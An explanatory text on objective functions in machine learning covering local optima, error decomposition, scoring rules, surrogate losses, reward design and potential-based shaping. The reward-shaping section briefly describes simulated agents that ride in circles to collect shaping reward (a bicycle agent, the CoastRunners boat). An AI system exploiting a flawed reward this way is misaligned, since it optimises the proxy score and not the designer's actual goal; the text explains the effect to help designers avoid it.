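# Objective functions and local optima in machine learning

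## What an objective function and a local optimum are

In machine learning, an objective function gives each candidate solution a number, and a search procedure looks for a solution that makes that number as high or as low as possible. A local optimum is a solution that scores at least as well as every nearby solution, although a distant one may score better. In most modern machine learning, engineers write a function that scores attempts at a task and let a search improve the attempts, instead of writing out the rules of the task by hand. The function may reward something other than what its designer wanted, and the search may stop at a local optimum when a better solution exists elsewhere.

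A machine learning system has three parts. The model is a formula that turns inputs into outputs and contains adjustable numbers called parameters (a large neural network has billions of them). The objective function scores each setting of the parameters. The search procedure, or learning algorithm, changes the parameters to improve the score. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a briefing for policymakers, use the example of CAPTCHA puzzles in which website visitors pick out the tiles that show a traffic light. The model takes in a tile and outputs a guess about whether it shows a traffic light. The objective function is the rate of wrong guesses on a set of old puzzles, and training makes many small changes to the parameters to lower that rate.

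The objective goes by several names. A loss is an objective to be minimised, usually a measure of prediction error. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by acting, the reward is the number the system receives at each step, and training aims to maximise the expected sum of those numbers. An evolutionary algorithm selects which candidates survive and reproduce using an objective called a fitness function. Rudner and Toner treat "objective", "cost", "loss" and "reward" function as roughly equivalent terms. Maximising a function is mathematically the same as minimising its negative.

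### A loss with two valleys

Suppose a model has a single parameter, $x$, and its loss is

$$f(x) = x^4 - 4x^2 + x.$$

The graph has two valleys with a hump between them, and the left valley is deeper. To get down into a valley, a search can use the slope of the curve, which is $f'(x) = 4x^3 - 8x + 1$. For a model with many parameters the counterpart of the slope is the gradient, a list with one slope for each parameter, which points in the direction of steepest rise. Gradient descent, which Augustin-Louis Cauchy proposed in 1847 and whose descendants train most neural networks today, takes repeated steps the opposite way:

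$$x_{\text{new}} = x - 0.05 \, f'(x).$$

The factor 0.05 is the step size, which the engineer chooses. At $x = 2$ the slope is 17, so the first step moves $x$ down by 0.85, to 1.15. This overshoots the bottom of the valley, which is near 1.35. At 1.15 the slope is about −2.12, so the next step moves $x$ back up by 0.11, and the steps shrink as the slope flattens. A run from $x = -2$ behaves similarly in the other valley.

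| Step | $x$, start at 2 | Loss | $x$, start at −2 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.000 | 2.00 | −2.000 | −2.00 |
| 1 | 1.150 | −2.39 | −1.250 | −5.06 |
| 2 | 1.256 | −2.57 | −1.409 | −5.41 |
| 3 | 1.312 | −2.61 | −1.463 | −5.44 |
| 4 | 1.335 | −2.62 | −1.472 | −5.44 |
| End | 1.347 | −2.62 | −1.473 | −5.44 |

Both runs end where the slope is zero, so the two endpoints can't be told apart by slope. The point near −1.47 is the global optimum (here a global minimum), meaning that no other solution is better. The point near 1.35 is a spurious local minimum, meaning a local minimum that is not global. The run that starts at 2 ends there, with a loss about 2.8 higher than at the global minimum.

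To get from the right valley to the left one, the search would have to cross the hump, which peaks near $x = 0.13$ at a loss of about 0.06. The loss would have to rise by almost 2.7 before it fell again, and gradient descent with small steps only lowers the loss. Plotting the curve shows both valleys when there is one parameter, but a loss over a billion parameters can't be plotted, and the gradient describes the loss only very close to the current point.

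The basin of attraction of an optimum is the set of starting points from which a given search ends at that optimum. The boundary near the hump is sharp. A start at 0.15 leads to the right valley, while a start at 0.10 leads to the left. The basins depend on the search as well as on the function. At $x = 2.6$ the slope is so steep, about 50.5, that the first step jumps over the right valley and the hump to 0.075, and the search then descends to the global minimum. This start therefore leads to a better solution than a start at $x = 2$, even though its initial loss is much worse (21.3 against 2.0). With a much smaller step size, the same start would lead to the right valley.

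Models with more than one parameter can have another kind of flat place. Add a second parameter, $y$, and let the loss be $f(x) + y^2$. At the top of the hump in $f$, with $y = 0$, the gradient is zero, but the loss falls in both directions along $x$ and rises in both directions along $y$. This is a saddle point, shaped like the top of a mountain pass. A run that starts with $x$ exactly at the top of the hump moves towards the saddle point and stays there. A run that starts slightly to one side slows down near the saddle point before moving into one of the valleys.

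This problem does not arise if the function is convex, which means that a straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph. Every local minimum of a convex function is a global one. If a lower point existed, the straight line from the local minimum to that point would slope downwards from the start, and the graph, which cannot rise above the line, would have to go down as well. The quartic is non-convex because the loss halfway between its two minima is about −0.08, far above the average of their values, −4.03. A non-convex function can have spurious local minima but need not, which matters for overparameterised networks (those with more parameters or units than they need to represent the target).

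### Four ways to miss what the designer wanted

In practice, the loss stands in for a true goal, which is whatever the designer wants, whether or not anyone has written it down. Rudner and Toner describe a robot that has to move a mug to a given place within a certain time, without breaking the mug or anything else. The designer cannot give that goal directly to a learning algorithm, so they write a proxy objective, a formula that might encourage the robot to keep its distance from other objects and penalize it for being slow or putting the mug in the wrong place. That formula does not account for coffee in the mug. The difference between the proxy objective and the true goal is called the specification error.

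Even with a perfect formula, the robot could still be clumsy. The model may be too simple to represent the right movements at any setting of its parameters, which is called approximation error. The robot may have trained on a limited set of kitchens that do not represent the ones it will work in, which is estimation error. Or the search may have stopped at a poor setting when a better one was available, as in the right-hand valley of the quartic, which is optimisation error. Someone who sees only the broken mug cannot tell whether one of these errors or a flawed formula caused it.

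Statisticians have an exact way to write down the last three. Let $L$ be the population loss, the average loss over all the cases that the system might meet. The training loss is the average over the cases in the training data, and it is the only one that the search can use. Four functions then matter:

- $f^*$, the function with the lowest population loss of all functions whatever;
- $f_{\text{class}}$, the one with the lowest population loss among those that the model can represent;
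- $f_{\text{train}}$, the one with the lowest training loss among those that the model can represent;
- $\hat f$, the one that the search actually returns.

The total shortfall is a sum of three differences:

$$L(\hat f) - L(f^*) = \underbrace{L(\hat f) - L(f_{\text{train}})}_{\text{optimisation}} + \underbrace{L(f_{\text{train}}) - L(f_{\text{class}})}_{\text{estimation}} + \underbrace{L(f_{\text{class}}) - L(f^*)}_{\text{approximation}}$$

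*Bias/Variance is not the same as Approximation/Estimation* (Brown and Ali, 2024) traces the estimation and approximation terms to work by Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis in the 1970s. It credits Léon Bottou and Olivier Bousquet with adding the optimisation term in 2007 because finding the global minimum of the training loss is often intractable. This decomposition differs from the better-known split into bias and variance. Brown and Ali prove that, for a broad family of losses, variance contains the optimisation error and part of the estimation error.

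*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) uses the same formula to argue that almost surely no real system reaches the lowest possible population loss, because models have finite size, data are finite and searches stop early. The paper calls the opposite belief the "Objective Satisfaction Assumption": $\hat f$ has the lowest population loss of all functions, so $L(\hat f) = L(f^*)$. Textbooks reflect this belief when they describe reinforcement learning as producing agents whose goal is to maximise reward, and people commonly talk as if a model trained to minimise a loss did minimise it. The argument is one step in a longer case for limiting how far developers optimise general-purpose AI.

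The sum excludes specification error because every term in it is measured against the proxy objective. Maier and colleagues treat this error separately and point out that a system could come arbitrarily close to the best possible score on the proxy and still do very badly on the true goal. The Objective Satisfaction Assumption could therefore hold in full even if the system left the coffee on the floor.

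Maier and colleagues label all three terms of the sum non-negative, but optimisation error can be negative. Approximation error is non-negative because nothing beats $f^*$, and estimation error is non-negative because nothing that the model can represent beats $f_{\text{class}}$ on the population. Although $f_{\text{train}}$ is the best function on the training data, the formula for optimisation error compares it with $\hat f$ on the population, where $\hat f$ may well be better.

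The quartic can show this too. Let $f(x)$ be the training loss, and suppose that its last term, $+x$, is an accident of a small sample and that over the whole population the term is $-x$. The population loss is then the mirror image of the training loss, with its deeper valley on the right. The search that got stuck at 1.35 has a population loss of −5.31. The exact minimiser of the training loss, at −1.47, has −2.50. The optimisation term is therefore −2.81, and it cancels nearly all of an estimation error of 2.95. (It can never do more than cancel it, since $\hat f$ cannot beat $f_{\text{class}}$.)

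That example is contrived, but the effect is common enough that engineers rely on it. They often stop gradient descent before it reaches a minimum, a practice known as early stopping. *EarlyStopping*, a 2025 paper on a software package for such methods, gives the usual explanation. It splits the population loss after a given number of steps into an approximation part, which usually shrinks as the search goes on, and a part due to noise in the data, which grows. The sum is lowest at some intermediate step.

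The cleanest proof is for least squares regression, which fits a linear formula by minimising squared errors. With suitable step sizes, gradient descent on this problem converges to an exact minimiser of the training loss, so if a run does better by stopping sooner, its optimisation term is clearly negative. In *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression*, Sonthalia, Lok and Rebrova (2024) derive an exact expression for the parameters after any number of steps. They prove that stopping early lowers the expected population loss for many common step-size schedules, whatever the distribution of the inputs. Stopping early fails to help under some schedules and when the training loss already includes a large enough penalty on the size of the parameters.

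Logistic regression, a standard method for sorting cases into two classes, provides a more dramatic example. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) studies it with noisy labels and more parameters than examples (2,000 and 1,000 in the paper's illustration). The model can then fit every training label, and it can always lower the training loss further by scaling up its parameters, which makes each prediction more confident. Some of those confident predictions are wrong on new cases, and the population loss grows without bound as training continues. If training stops at a well-chosen time, the population loss instead approaches its lowest possible value as the data increase. However, the theorem's stopping time depends on the true parameters, which engineers don't know. The formula also fits this case only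 loosely, because a training loss that can always go lower has no minimiser to serve as $f_{\text{train}}$.

Measuring the optimisation error on the training loss, as *Stability and Convergence Trade-off of Iterative Optimization Algorithms* (2018) does, keeps the sign that Maier and colleagues want, because nothing can beat the training minimiser on that loss. The three terms above then no longer add up to the population shortfall, and a different term has to cover the gap between training loss and population loss.

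The correction leaves the case against the Objective Satisfaction Assumption almost unchanged. The total still cannot be negative, and it is zero only if the search happens to return a function as good as $f^*$. The correction does defeat the narrower claim that any single nonzero term refutes the assumption, since an optimisation term and an estimation term could in principle cancel exactly. In practice, it also means that a lower training loss is not always an improvement. Maier and colleagues nearly make this point when they remark that estimation error can count as a second source of misspecification, because the training loss is a proxy for the population loss, much as the population loss is a proxy for what the designer wants.

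The rest of the text first covers objectives in prediction, reinforcement learning and evolutionary search. It then covers the search process, including where it stops and what it takes to go further. After that, it discusses how the two interact, since the harm from a faulty objective depends on how well the search optimises it.

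## How objectives are written for prediction

An engineer who builds a predictor makes four choices: what the model will output, how to score a single error, how to combine the scores from many cases, and what penalty to add for properties of the model. Together these choices define the training loss, and each can change which model minimises it.

Specification error often starts with the choice of output. A hospital that wants to know which patients need the most care may only have records of how long each patient stayed. If staff sent some very sick patients home early because the hospital was short of beds, a model that predicts length of stay perfectly will still rank those patients as needing little care. The hospital must also decide whether the model should output a number of days, a probability, such as that of a stay longer than a week, or a yes or no.

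### Means, medians and quantiles

Suppose that five patients with identical records stayed in hospital for 1, 2, 2, 3 and 12 days. Because their records are the same, the model has to output the same number, $a$, for all five. If the loss for a patient who stayed $y$ days is the squared error, $(y - a)^2$, the best output is 4, the mean. If it is the absolute error, $|y - a|$, the best output is 2, the median.

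To see why squared error yields the mean, let $Y$ be the outcome for patients with a given record, and let $m$ be its mean. Then

$$E[(Y-a)^2] = E[(Y-m)^2] + 2(m-a)\,E[Y-m] + (m-a)^2.$$

The middle term is zero because the average deviation of $Y$ from its mean is zero. The first term does not depend on $a$, so the loss is lowest when $a = m$. This argument holds for each input separately, so the function with the lowest population loss outputs the conditional mean, the average outcome among cases that share the input.

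With absolute error, raising $a$ by a small amount adds that amount to the error for every outcome below $a$ and subtracts it for every outcome above. Raising $a$ therefore reduces the total error until half the outcomes lie below it, which is the median. If each day of underestimation counts nine times as much as a day of overestimation, raising $a$ reduces the total loss until nine outcomes in ten lie below it. This is the 0.9 quantile, which is 12 days for the five patients. The same data give 4, 2 or 12, depending on the loss. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) concludes that anyone who requests a single-number forecast should either announce the scoring function in advance or name the quantity they want, such as the mean or a particular quantile.

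The same paper shows that the losses that yield the mean are the Bregman functions, which have the form $\phi(y) - \phi(a) - \phi'(a)(y-a)$ for a convex function $\phi$. Squared error is the case $\phi(t) = t^2$. *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss* (2021) adds that the best output is unique if $\phi$ is strictly convex. These losses share the same best output but rank other outputs differently, so a model too simple to output every conditional mean will give different outputs when trained on different losses.

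### Losses that yield true probabilities

When the output is a probability, the engineer wants a loss that is lowest when the stated probability is the true one. Statisticians study such losses under the name of proper scoring rules, which researchers in the 1970s applied to forecasts in meteorology, economics and psychology, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025). Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give the standard definition. Let $S(P, Q)$ be the expected reward for a forecaster who announces the distribution $P$ when outcomes follow $Q$. The rule is proper if

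$$S(Q,Q) \ge S(P,Q) \quad \text{for all } P \text{ and } Q,$$

and strictly proper if equality holds only when $P = Q$. Machine learning flips the sign and minimises.

The most common strictly proper loss is the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the forecast probability of the actual outcome. Its expected value is the cross-entropy. If the true probability of rain is $q$ and the forecast is $p$, the expected log loss is $-q\log p - (1-q)\log(1-p)$. Its slope in $p$ is $-q/p + (1-q)/(1-p)$, which is zero only at $p = q$. The table compares this loss with three others on a day when the true chance of rain is 70%. The Brier score is the sum of the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and the outcome, and the linear loss is one minus the forecast probability of the actual outcome.

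| Forecast | Log loss | Brier score | Linear loss | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.42 + 0.08 = 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| 90% | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| 100% | infinite | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

A forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance of happening minimizes the expected log loss and Brier score by announcing 70%. The linear loss is improper because the same forecaster does best by announcing 100%. The error rate is proper but not strictly proper, because every forecast above 50% does equally well.

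Even a strictly proper scoring rule can fail if the forecasts are continuous and the data are discrete. Gneiting and Raftery describe a 2005 forecasting contest that used the log score for probability densities, which describe continuous quantities, although the target values were discrete. Because a density can rise without limit at a single point, the score favoured forecasts with tall, narrow spikes at the possible values.

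Cross-entropy is also the objective for pretraining language models, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For a text of $T$ tokens and a model with parameters $\theta$, the loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

At each position, the model gives every possible next token a probability, and the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave the token that actually follows. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.61. A model has the lowest expected loss on the kind of text used for training when its probabilities match how often each token follows in that context. If 30% of writers who begin a sentence in a certain way finish it with the same mistake, that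 model gives the mistake a probability of 30%. After this pretraining, developers usually train the model on other objectives, including rewards from models fitted to human preferences.

### Averages and penalties

Most training losses average over cases, so small improvements in common cases can outweigh large errors in rare ones. Suppose one model has a loss of 0.1 on 990 cases and 5 on the other 10, while a second has a loss of 0.2 on all 1,000. The first has the better average (0.149 against 0.2), although its loss on the 10 rare cases is 25 times the second model's. An engineer who cares about the rare cases can give them more weight or minimise the worst loss instead of the average.

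The last choice is the penalty, which is often a constant $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared parameters. If $a$ is the only parameter in the hospital example, minimising the average squared error plus $\lambda a^2$ gives $a = m/(1+\lambda)$. With $\lambda = 0.25$, the output falls from the mean of 4 days to 3.2. Engineers accept this distortion because the penalty makes the result less sensitive to chance variation in the sample, which lowers the estimation error. The logistic regression problem that Wu and colleagues studied also has a minimiser when this kind of penalty is added, whereas without one the training loss can keep decreasing forever.

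### Why classifiers don't train on their error rate

If the output is a yes or no, the natural objective is the share of wrong answers, but gradient descent can't use it. A small change in the parameters usually changes no answers, so the slope is zero almost everywhere, and the error rate jumps where an answer flips. Other search methods don't remove the difficulty. Rigollet and Li (2015) note in *Mathematics of Machine Learning* that minimising the error rate on the training data is NP-hard for some models, which means nobody knows an algorithm that solves every instance quickly.

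Engineers therefore minimise a surrogate loss, a smoother function used in place of the error rate. Let the right answer $y$ be $1$ or $-1$, and let the model output a score $f(x)$ whose sign is its answer. The product $y f(x)$, called the margin, is positive when the model's answer is right. The logistic loss, $\log(1 + e^{-\text{margin}})$, is cross-entropy in this notation. Two other common surrogates are the hinge loss, $\max(0, 1 - \text{margin})$, and the exponential loss, $e^{-\text{margin}}$. All three are convex in the score.

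*Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* (Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe, 2006) shows when minimising a surrogate also minimises the error rate. A surrogate is classification-calibrated if, at any input where one answer is more likely than the other, forcing the score to be zero or to have the wrong sign makes the lowest achievable expected loss strictly higher. A surrogate is calibrated if and only if, for every data distribution, any sequence of models whose surrogate loss approaches the lowest possible value also approaches the lowest possible error rate.

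A convex surrogate is calibrated exactly when it is differentiable at zero margin and its slope there is negative. The common surrogates meet this condition, but Bartlett and colleagues construct one that doesn't. It equals $e^{-2\,\text{margin}}$ for margins up to zero and $e^{-\text{margin}}$ above, so it is convex and always decreasing but has a kink at zero. If the probability of a positive answer is 0.4, the score that minimizes the expected loss is exactly zero, which doesn't indicate that "no" is more likely. Convexity isn't necessary for calibration either. The same paper shows that an S-shaped, non-convex surrogate is calibrated.

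The theory also bounds how far a model's error rate can be from the lowest possible, based on how far its expected loss is from its own lowest value. If the expected hinge loss is within 0.02 of its lowest possible value, the error rate is within 0.02 of the lowest possible. For the exponential loss, the same gap guarantees only that the error rate is within about 0.2 of the lowest possible.

These gaps compare the model with the best of all functions, not with the best function the model can represent. A limited model may never get close to the best of all functions, and minimising the surrogate can then select a model that makes more mistakes than necessary. For example, one mistake with a margin of −5 has an exponential loss of about 148, so reducing that loss may outweigh getting several borderline cases wrong. A loss that is convex in the score also need not be convex in the parameters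 if the score comes from a neural network. Bartlett and colleagues wrote in 2006 that convex methods had largely displaced neural networks, but neural networks have since made non-convex training common again, usually with cross-entropy as the loss.

### When one mistake costs more than another

A classifier that outputs probabilities still needs a threshold to turn them into decisions. The default is usually 0.5, which is most likely not the best choice for the task, according to the scikit-learn machine learning library's guide *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) replaces this default with the rule of predicting the class with the lowest expected cost.

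Suppose a missed pneumonia has a loss of 9 and a false alarm has a loss of 1. For a patient with probability $p$ of pneumonia, the expected loss is $9p$ if they are sent home and $1-p$ if they are treated. Treatment has the lower expected loss when $9p > 1-p$, which means $p > 0.1$. Among 100 patients who each have a probability of 0.2, a treatment threshold of 0.5 misses 20 cases, for a total loss of 180. A threshold of 0.1 leads to treatment for all 100, with 80 false alarms and a total loss of 80.

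Engineers can instead account for the unequal harms of the two errors during training by multiplying the loss on every pneumonia case by nine. If the true probability of pneumonia is $q$, the output that minimises this weighted cross-entropy is $9q/(9q + 1 - q)$. At $q = 0.1$ this output equals 0.5, so in theory both methods select the same patients for treatment.

Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) tested whether this holds in practice, with weights of 99 to 1, in *Misaligned by Design*, a working paper that has not been peer reviewed. They trained some networks on the weighted loss and others on ordinary cross-entropy, then converted the second group's outputs with the formula above, using 99 in place of 9. They scored both groups by the weighted loss on new images.

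One application used 91,324 chest X-rays and a 121-layer network, and put the extra weight on one of four conditions at a time. The other used a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to classify small photographs, with the extra weight on cats in the CIFAR-10 collection and on maple trees in CIFAR-100. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Class with extra weight | Loss, costs in training | Loss, costs applied afterwards | Reduction |
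|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 7.0% |
| Pneumothorax | 0.370 | 0.347 | 6.2% |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.401 | 0.383 | 4.5% |
| Infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 1.4% |
| Cat | 0.033 | 0.024 | 27.3% |
| Maple tree | 0.188 | 0.159 | 15.4% |

Training without the costs did better than training with them in every case, and for all but infiltration its worst run beat the other method's best. The final decisions improved less, with their cost-weighted score rising 5.8% for pneumonia, under 1% for the photographs, and not at all for cardiomegaly or infiltration.

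Autor and colleagues explain the result by separating how a network learns the probabilities from how it chooses an output given them. The weights train the network to choose the right output but weaken the training signal for learning the probabilities. With pneumonia weighted 99 to 1, the best output is 0.977 if the probability of pneumonia is 0.3 and 0.993 if it is 0.6. Learning to tell such patients apart hardly changes the output, so the gradient for learning to do so is weak. In the extreme case, with all the weight on pneumonia, the best output is 1 for every X-ray, so the network doesn't need to learn the probabilities at all.

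The experiments don't establish that this is the cause. Converting the outputs only adds a constant to the network's final score for each class, which the network could have learned to do itself. Weighted training therefore missed a better solution that the network could represent, because of either an optimisation error or an estimation error. The incentive account implies an optimisation error. But pneumonia makes up only 0.3% of the training images, so roughly 190 images carry almost a quarter of the total weight, and a network could easily overfit to them, which would be an estimation error. Autor and colleagues reject a related statistical explanation because ordinary training does worse than weighted training if nobody converts its outputs. That shows that the conversion is necessary, but doesn't explain why the converted outputs do better than weighted training. Comparing the two methods'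 weighted losses on the training images would help, since a lower loss for weighted training would suggest an estimation error.

The result may also not generalise to every classifier. Earlier work by three of the four authors found only small effects with two classes. Weighted training also has an advantage when a model is too simple to represent the true probabilities, because the weights can make it fit the cases near the threshold more closely.

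### Several aims at once

Weighting misses against false alarms combines two aims into one number, and many systems combine more. Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold2, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins, on a weighted sum of several losses, which Boge examines in *The Epistemic Alignment Problem of Machine Learning*. The main term measures how far the predicted atoms lie from their true positions, and the others concern further geometric properties or evolutionary information. No term rewards understanding how proteins fold, which Boge counts among the field's aims. Adjusting the weights on the existing terms can't fix this omission, although Boge cites evidence that the network may have learned something about the physics of folding anyway.

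Even if every aim has a term, a weighted sum can't reach every reasonable compromise. Suppose that a hospital can choose among three classifiers, with these results per 1,000 patients:

| Classifier | Missed cases | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 9 |
| B | 9 | 1 |
| C | 6 | 6 |

All three lie on the Pareto front, the set of solutions for which no alternative is better on one aim without being worse on another. If missed cases get a weight $w$ between 0 and 1, and false alarms get the weight $1-w$, then A scores $9 - 8w$, B scores $1 + 8w$ and C always scores 6. A or B scores 5 or less at every value of $w$, so minimizing the weighted score never selects C. The choice switches directly from B to A as $w$ passes 0.5.

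This is because the point halfway between A and B on a plot of the two counts is (5, 5), which is better than C on both. The weighted sum at that point is the average of the sums for A and B, so at least one of them must score better than C. For the same reason, a weighted sum can't select any solution that lies behind a straight line between two others, as solutions do where the front is non-convex. The front has no such parts if the losses and the set of allowed parameters are convex, but this isn't guaranteed for neural networks.

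The hospital could reach C by minimising the larger of the two counts, or by minimising false alarms subject to at most six missed cases. If it is willing to let chance influence a diagnosis, it could do better than C by flipping a coin for each patient to choose between A and B, which gives an average of five missed cases and five false alarms.

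## How rewards and fitness functions are written

A robot that turns left instead of right changes what it encounters afterwards, so its designer has to score whole sequences of decisions. A classifier that detects pneumonia doesn't need this, because its output doesn't affect which X-ray it receives next. In reinforcement learning, the designer scores a sequence by rewarding the system, called the agent, after each action. Evolutionary algorithms usually score a finished candidate as a whole.

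### Return and discounting

At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, and its policy (the rule by which it chooses actions) selects an action. The return is the sum of the rewards that follow, with later rewards counting for less:

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \cdots$$

The objective is the expected return, and the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. When $\gamma$ is below 1, even an endless stream of rewards has a finite return. For example, a reward of 1 at every step gives a return of 10 if $\gamma = 0.9$. When $\gamma = 1$, the return is a plain sum, which suits tasks that are certain to end.

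The choice of discount factor $\gamma$ can change which policy is best. Suppose a robot can collect a reward of 15 now or a reward of 100 after a delay of 20 steps. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the delayed reward is worth about 12, so the best policy takes the 15. With $\gamma = 0.99$, it is worth about 82, so the best policy waits.

### Which goals a reward can express

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis, which is that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single number received over time. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), Bowling, Martin and colleagues worked out which conditions a goal must meet for this to be true. They treat a goal as a preference between histories (sequences of observations and actions) and between lotteries over histories.

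Their first four conditions are the standard axioms of rational choice, due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern:

- Completeness: any two lotteries can be compared, even if the verdict is indifference.
- Transitivity: the preferences do not run in a circle.
- Independence: if $A$ is better than $B$, then a coin flip between $A$ and $C$ is better than the same coin flip between $B$ and $C$.
- Continuity: if $B$ ranks between $A$ and $C$, some lottery over $A$ and $C$ is exactly as good as $B$.

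A preference that meets these conditions has a utility function $u$ whose expected value ranks the lotteries. The designer could then set each reward equal to the change in utility since the previous step. But that change may depend on everything that has happened so far, and standard methods use a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step. The fifth condition closes this gap. Write $t \cdot A$ for the lottery $A$ with the step $t$ placed in front of it. The condition is that

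$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,[u(A) - u(B)],$$

where $\gamma(t)$ is between 0 and 1 and depends only on $t$. Bowling and colleagues prove that a preference meets all five conditions if and only if some Markov reward $r$ and discount $\gamma$ satisfy $u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$ for every history $h$. The discount may differ from step to step.

Quite ordinary goals break the fifth condition. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, describe a task with two states and two actions in which the agent has to choose a different action in each state. Imagine a robot that moves back and forth between two rooms and lights either a red or a blue lamp in each. The designer accepts red then blue, or blue then red, but not the same colour twice. Since the robot visits the rooms in the same order whatever it does, the return $V$ of a policy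 is a weighted sum of one reward for its choice in the first room and one for its choice in the second. It follows that

$$V(\text{red, blue}) + V(\text{blue, red}) = V(\text{red, red}) + V(\text{blue, blue}).$$

If both acceptable policies have the highest possible return, then so do both unacceptable ones. The designer prefers blue after red and red after blue, which violates the fifth condition, because under that condition a shared first step can shrink the difference between two continuations but never reverse it.

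A designer who is content with one of the acceptable policies can reward red in the first room and blue in the second. Otherwise, the designer can express the task by adding the last colour to the state and giving a reward of 1 for each change of colour. The theorem therefore limits what a reward can express under a particular description of the state, and a richer description often removes the limit.

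A richer state doesn't help with every goal. Suppose a taxi company wants the fastest trips possible with at most a 1% chance of a crash. The fast route has a 2% chance of a crash and the slow route has none. The company prefers the slow route to the fast one, which breaks the limit, but it most prefers choosing between them by coin flip, which meets the limit and is faster on average than the slow route. No single reward can produce that ranking, because the expected return of the coin flip is the average of the other two and cannot exceed both. Bowling and colleagues show that constrained goals like this can violate independence and continuity. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) studies agents that receive several reward signals at once, which can express more tasks than one signal can.

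To see how common inexpressible tasks are, Abel and colleagues generated small environments, most of them with four states and three actions, and drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no matching reward, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. Real tasks are not random sets of policies, so these shares are weak evidence of how common the problem is in practice. When a suitable reward exists and the designer knows the environment exactly, an efficient algorithm can find one. However, some tasks have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both, so a designer who doesn't know which environment the agent will face may be unable to write a suitable reward.

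### Sparse rewards, dense rewards and the bicycle

Designers can often write a reward that matches the true goal exactly by giving 1 for success and 0 for everything else. But an untrained agent may never receive such a sparse reward. If success takes 20 correct choices in a row between two actions, an agent that acts at random succeeds about once in a million attempts, and its failures all score the same. A dense reward also gives credit for signs of progress. Adding rewards to guide learning in this way is called reward shaping.

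Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. According to a passage quoted by Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides, the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. Half of each circle earned a reward and the other half cost nothing. (The boat in the video game CoastRunners, which comes up later, circled for a similar reason.)

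Klassen reduces the problem to a row of four states with a goal at the end. Each step between the states has a reward of -1, and the final step into the goal has a reward of 100. The designer then adds 3 for each step forward between the states. The table shows the undiscounted totals, including those for a corrected version that also subtracts 3 for each step back.

| Reward | Step forward | Step back | One forward, one back | Straight to the goal |
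|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −1 | −1 | −2 | 97 |
| Bonus for forward steps | 2 | −1 | 1 | 106 |
| Bonus and matching penalty | 2 | −4 | −2 | 106 |

An agent that receives only the bonus gains 1 each time it shuttles between two neighbouring states and back, and can eventually collect more than 106. With the matching penalty added, it loses exactly as much reward on a round trip as it did originally.

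Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this correction into a theorem. Let $\Phi$, the potential, be any function that gives each state a number. If the designer adds

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$, the best policy does not change. To prove it, add up the extra rewards over $T$ steps, discounted as usual:

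$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

The sum telescopes because each step adds a term $\gamma^{t+1}\Phi(s_{t+1})$ that the next step cancels. If $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, the first term on the right shrinks to zero as $T$ grows, leaving $-\Phi(s_0)$. Every policy starts in the same state, so every policy's return changes by the same amount and their ranking stays the same. If an episode can end, the designer should set the potential to zero wherever it ends, because the leftover term could otherwise favour one ending over another.

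For the bicycle, the natural potential is minus the distance to the goal in metres. Without discounting, the agent gains 1 for each metre closer and loses 1 for each metre further away, so a full circle gives a total of 0. With discounting, the agent receives extra rewards for standing still, but their total is no higher than for riding to the goal. If $\gamma = 0.99$, an agent that stands still 100 metres from the goal receives $0.99 \times (-100) + 100 = 1$ at every step. The discounted sum of these rewards over endless steps is 100, and an agent that rides to the goal from the same place also collects a discounted total of 100 in extra rewards.

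Ng and colleagues also show that this form is necessary. Any other added reward can make a worse policy optimal in some environment, so a designer who uses one needs to know more about the particular environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the result by characterising all the changes to a reward that preserve the optimal policies.

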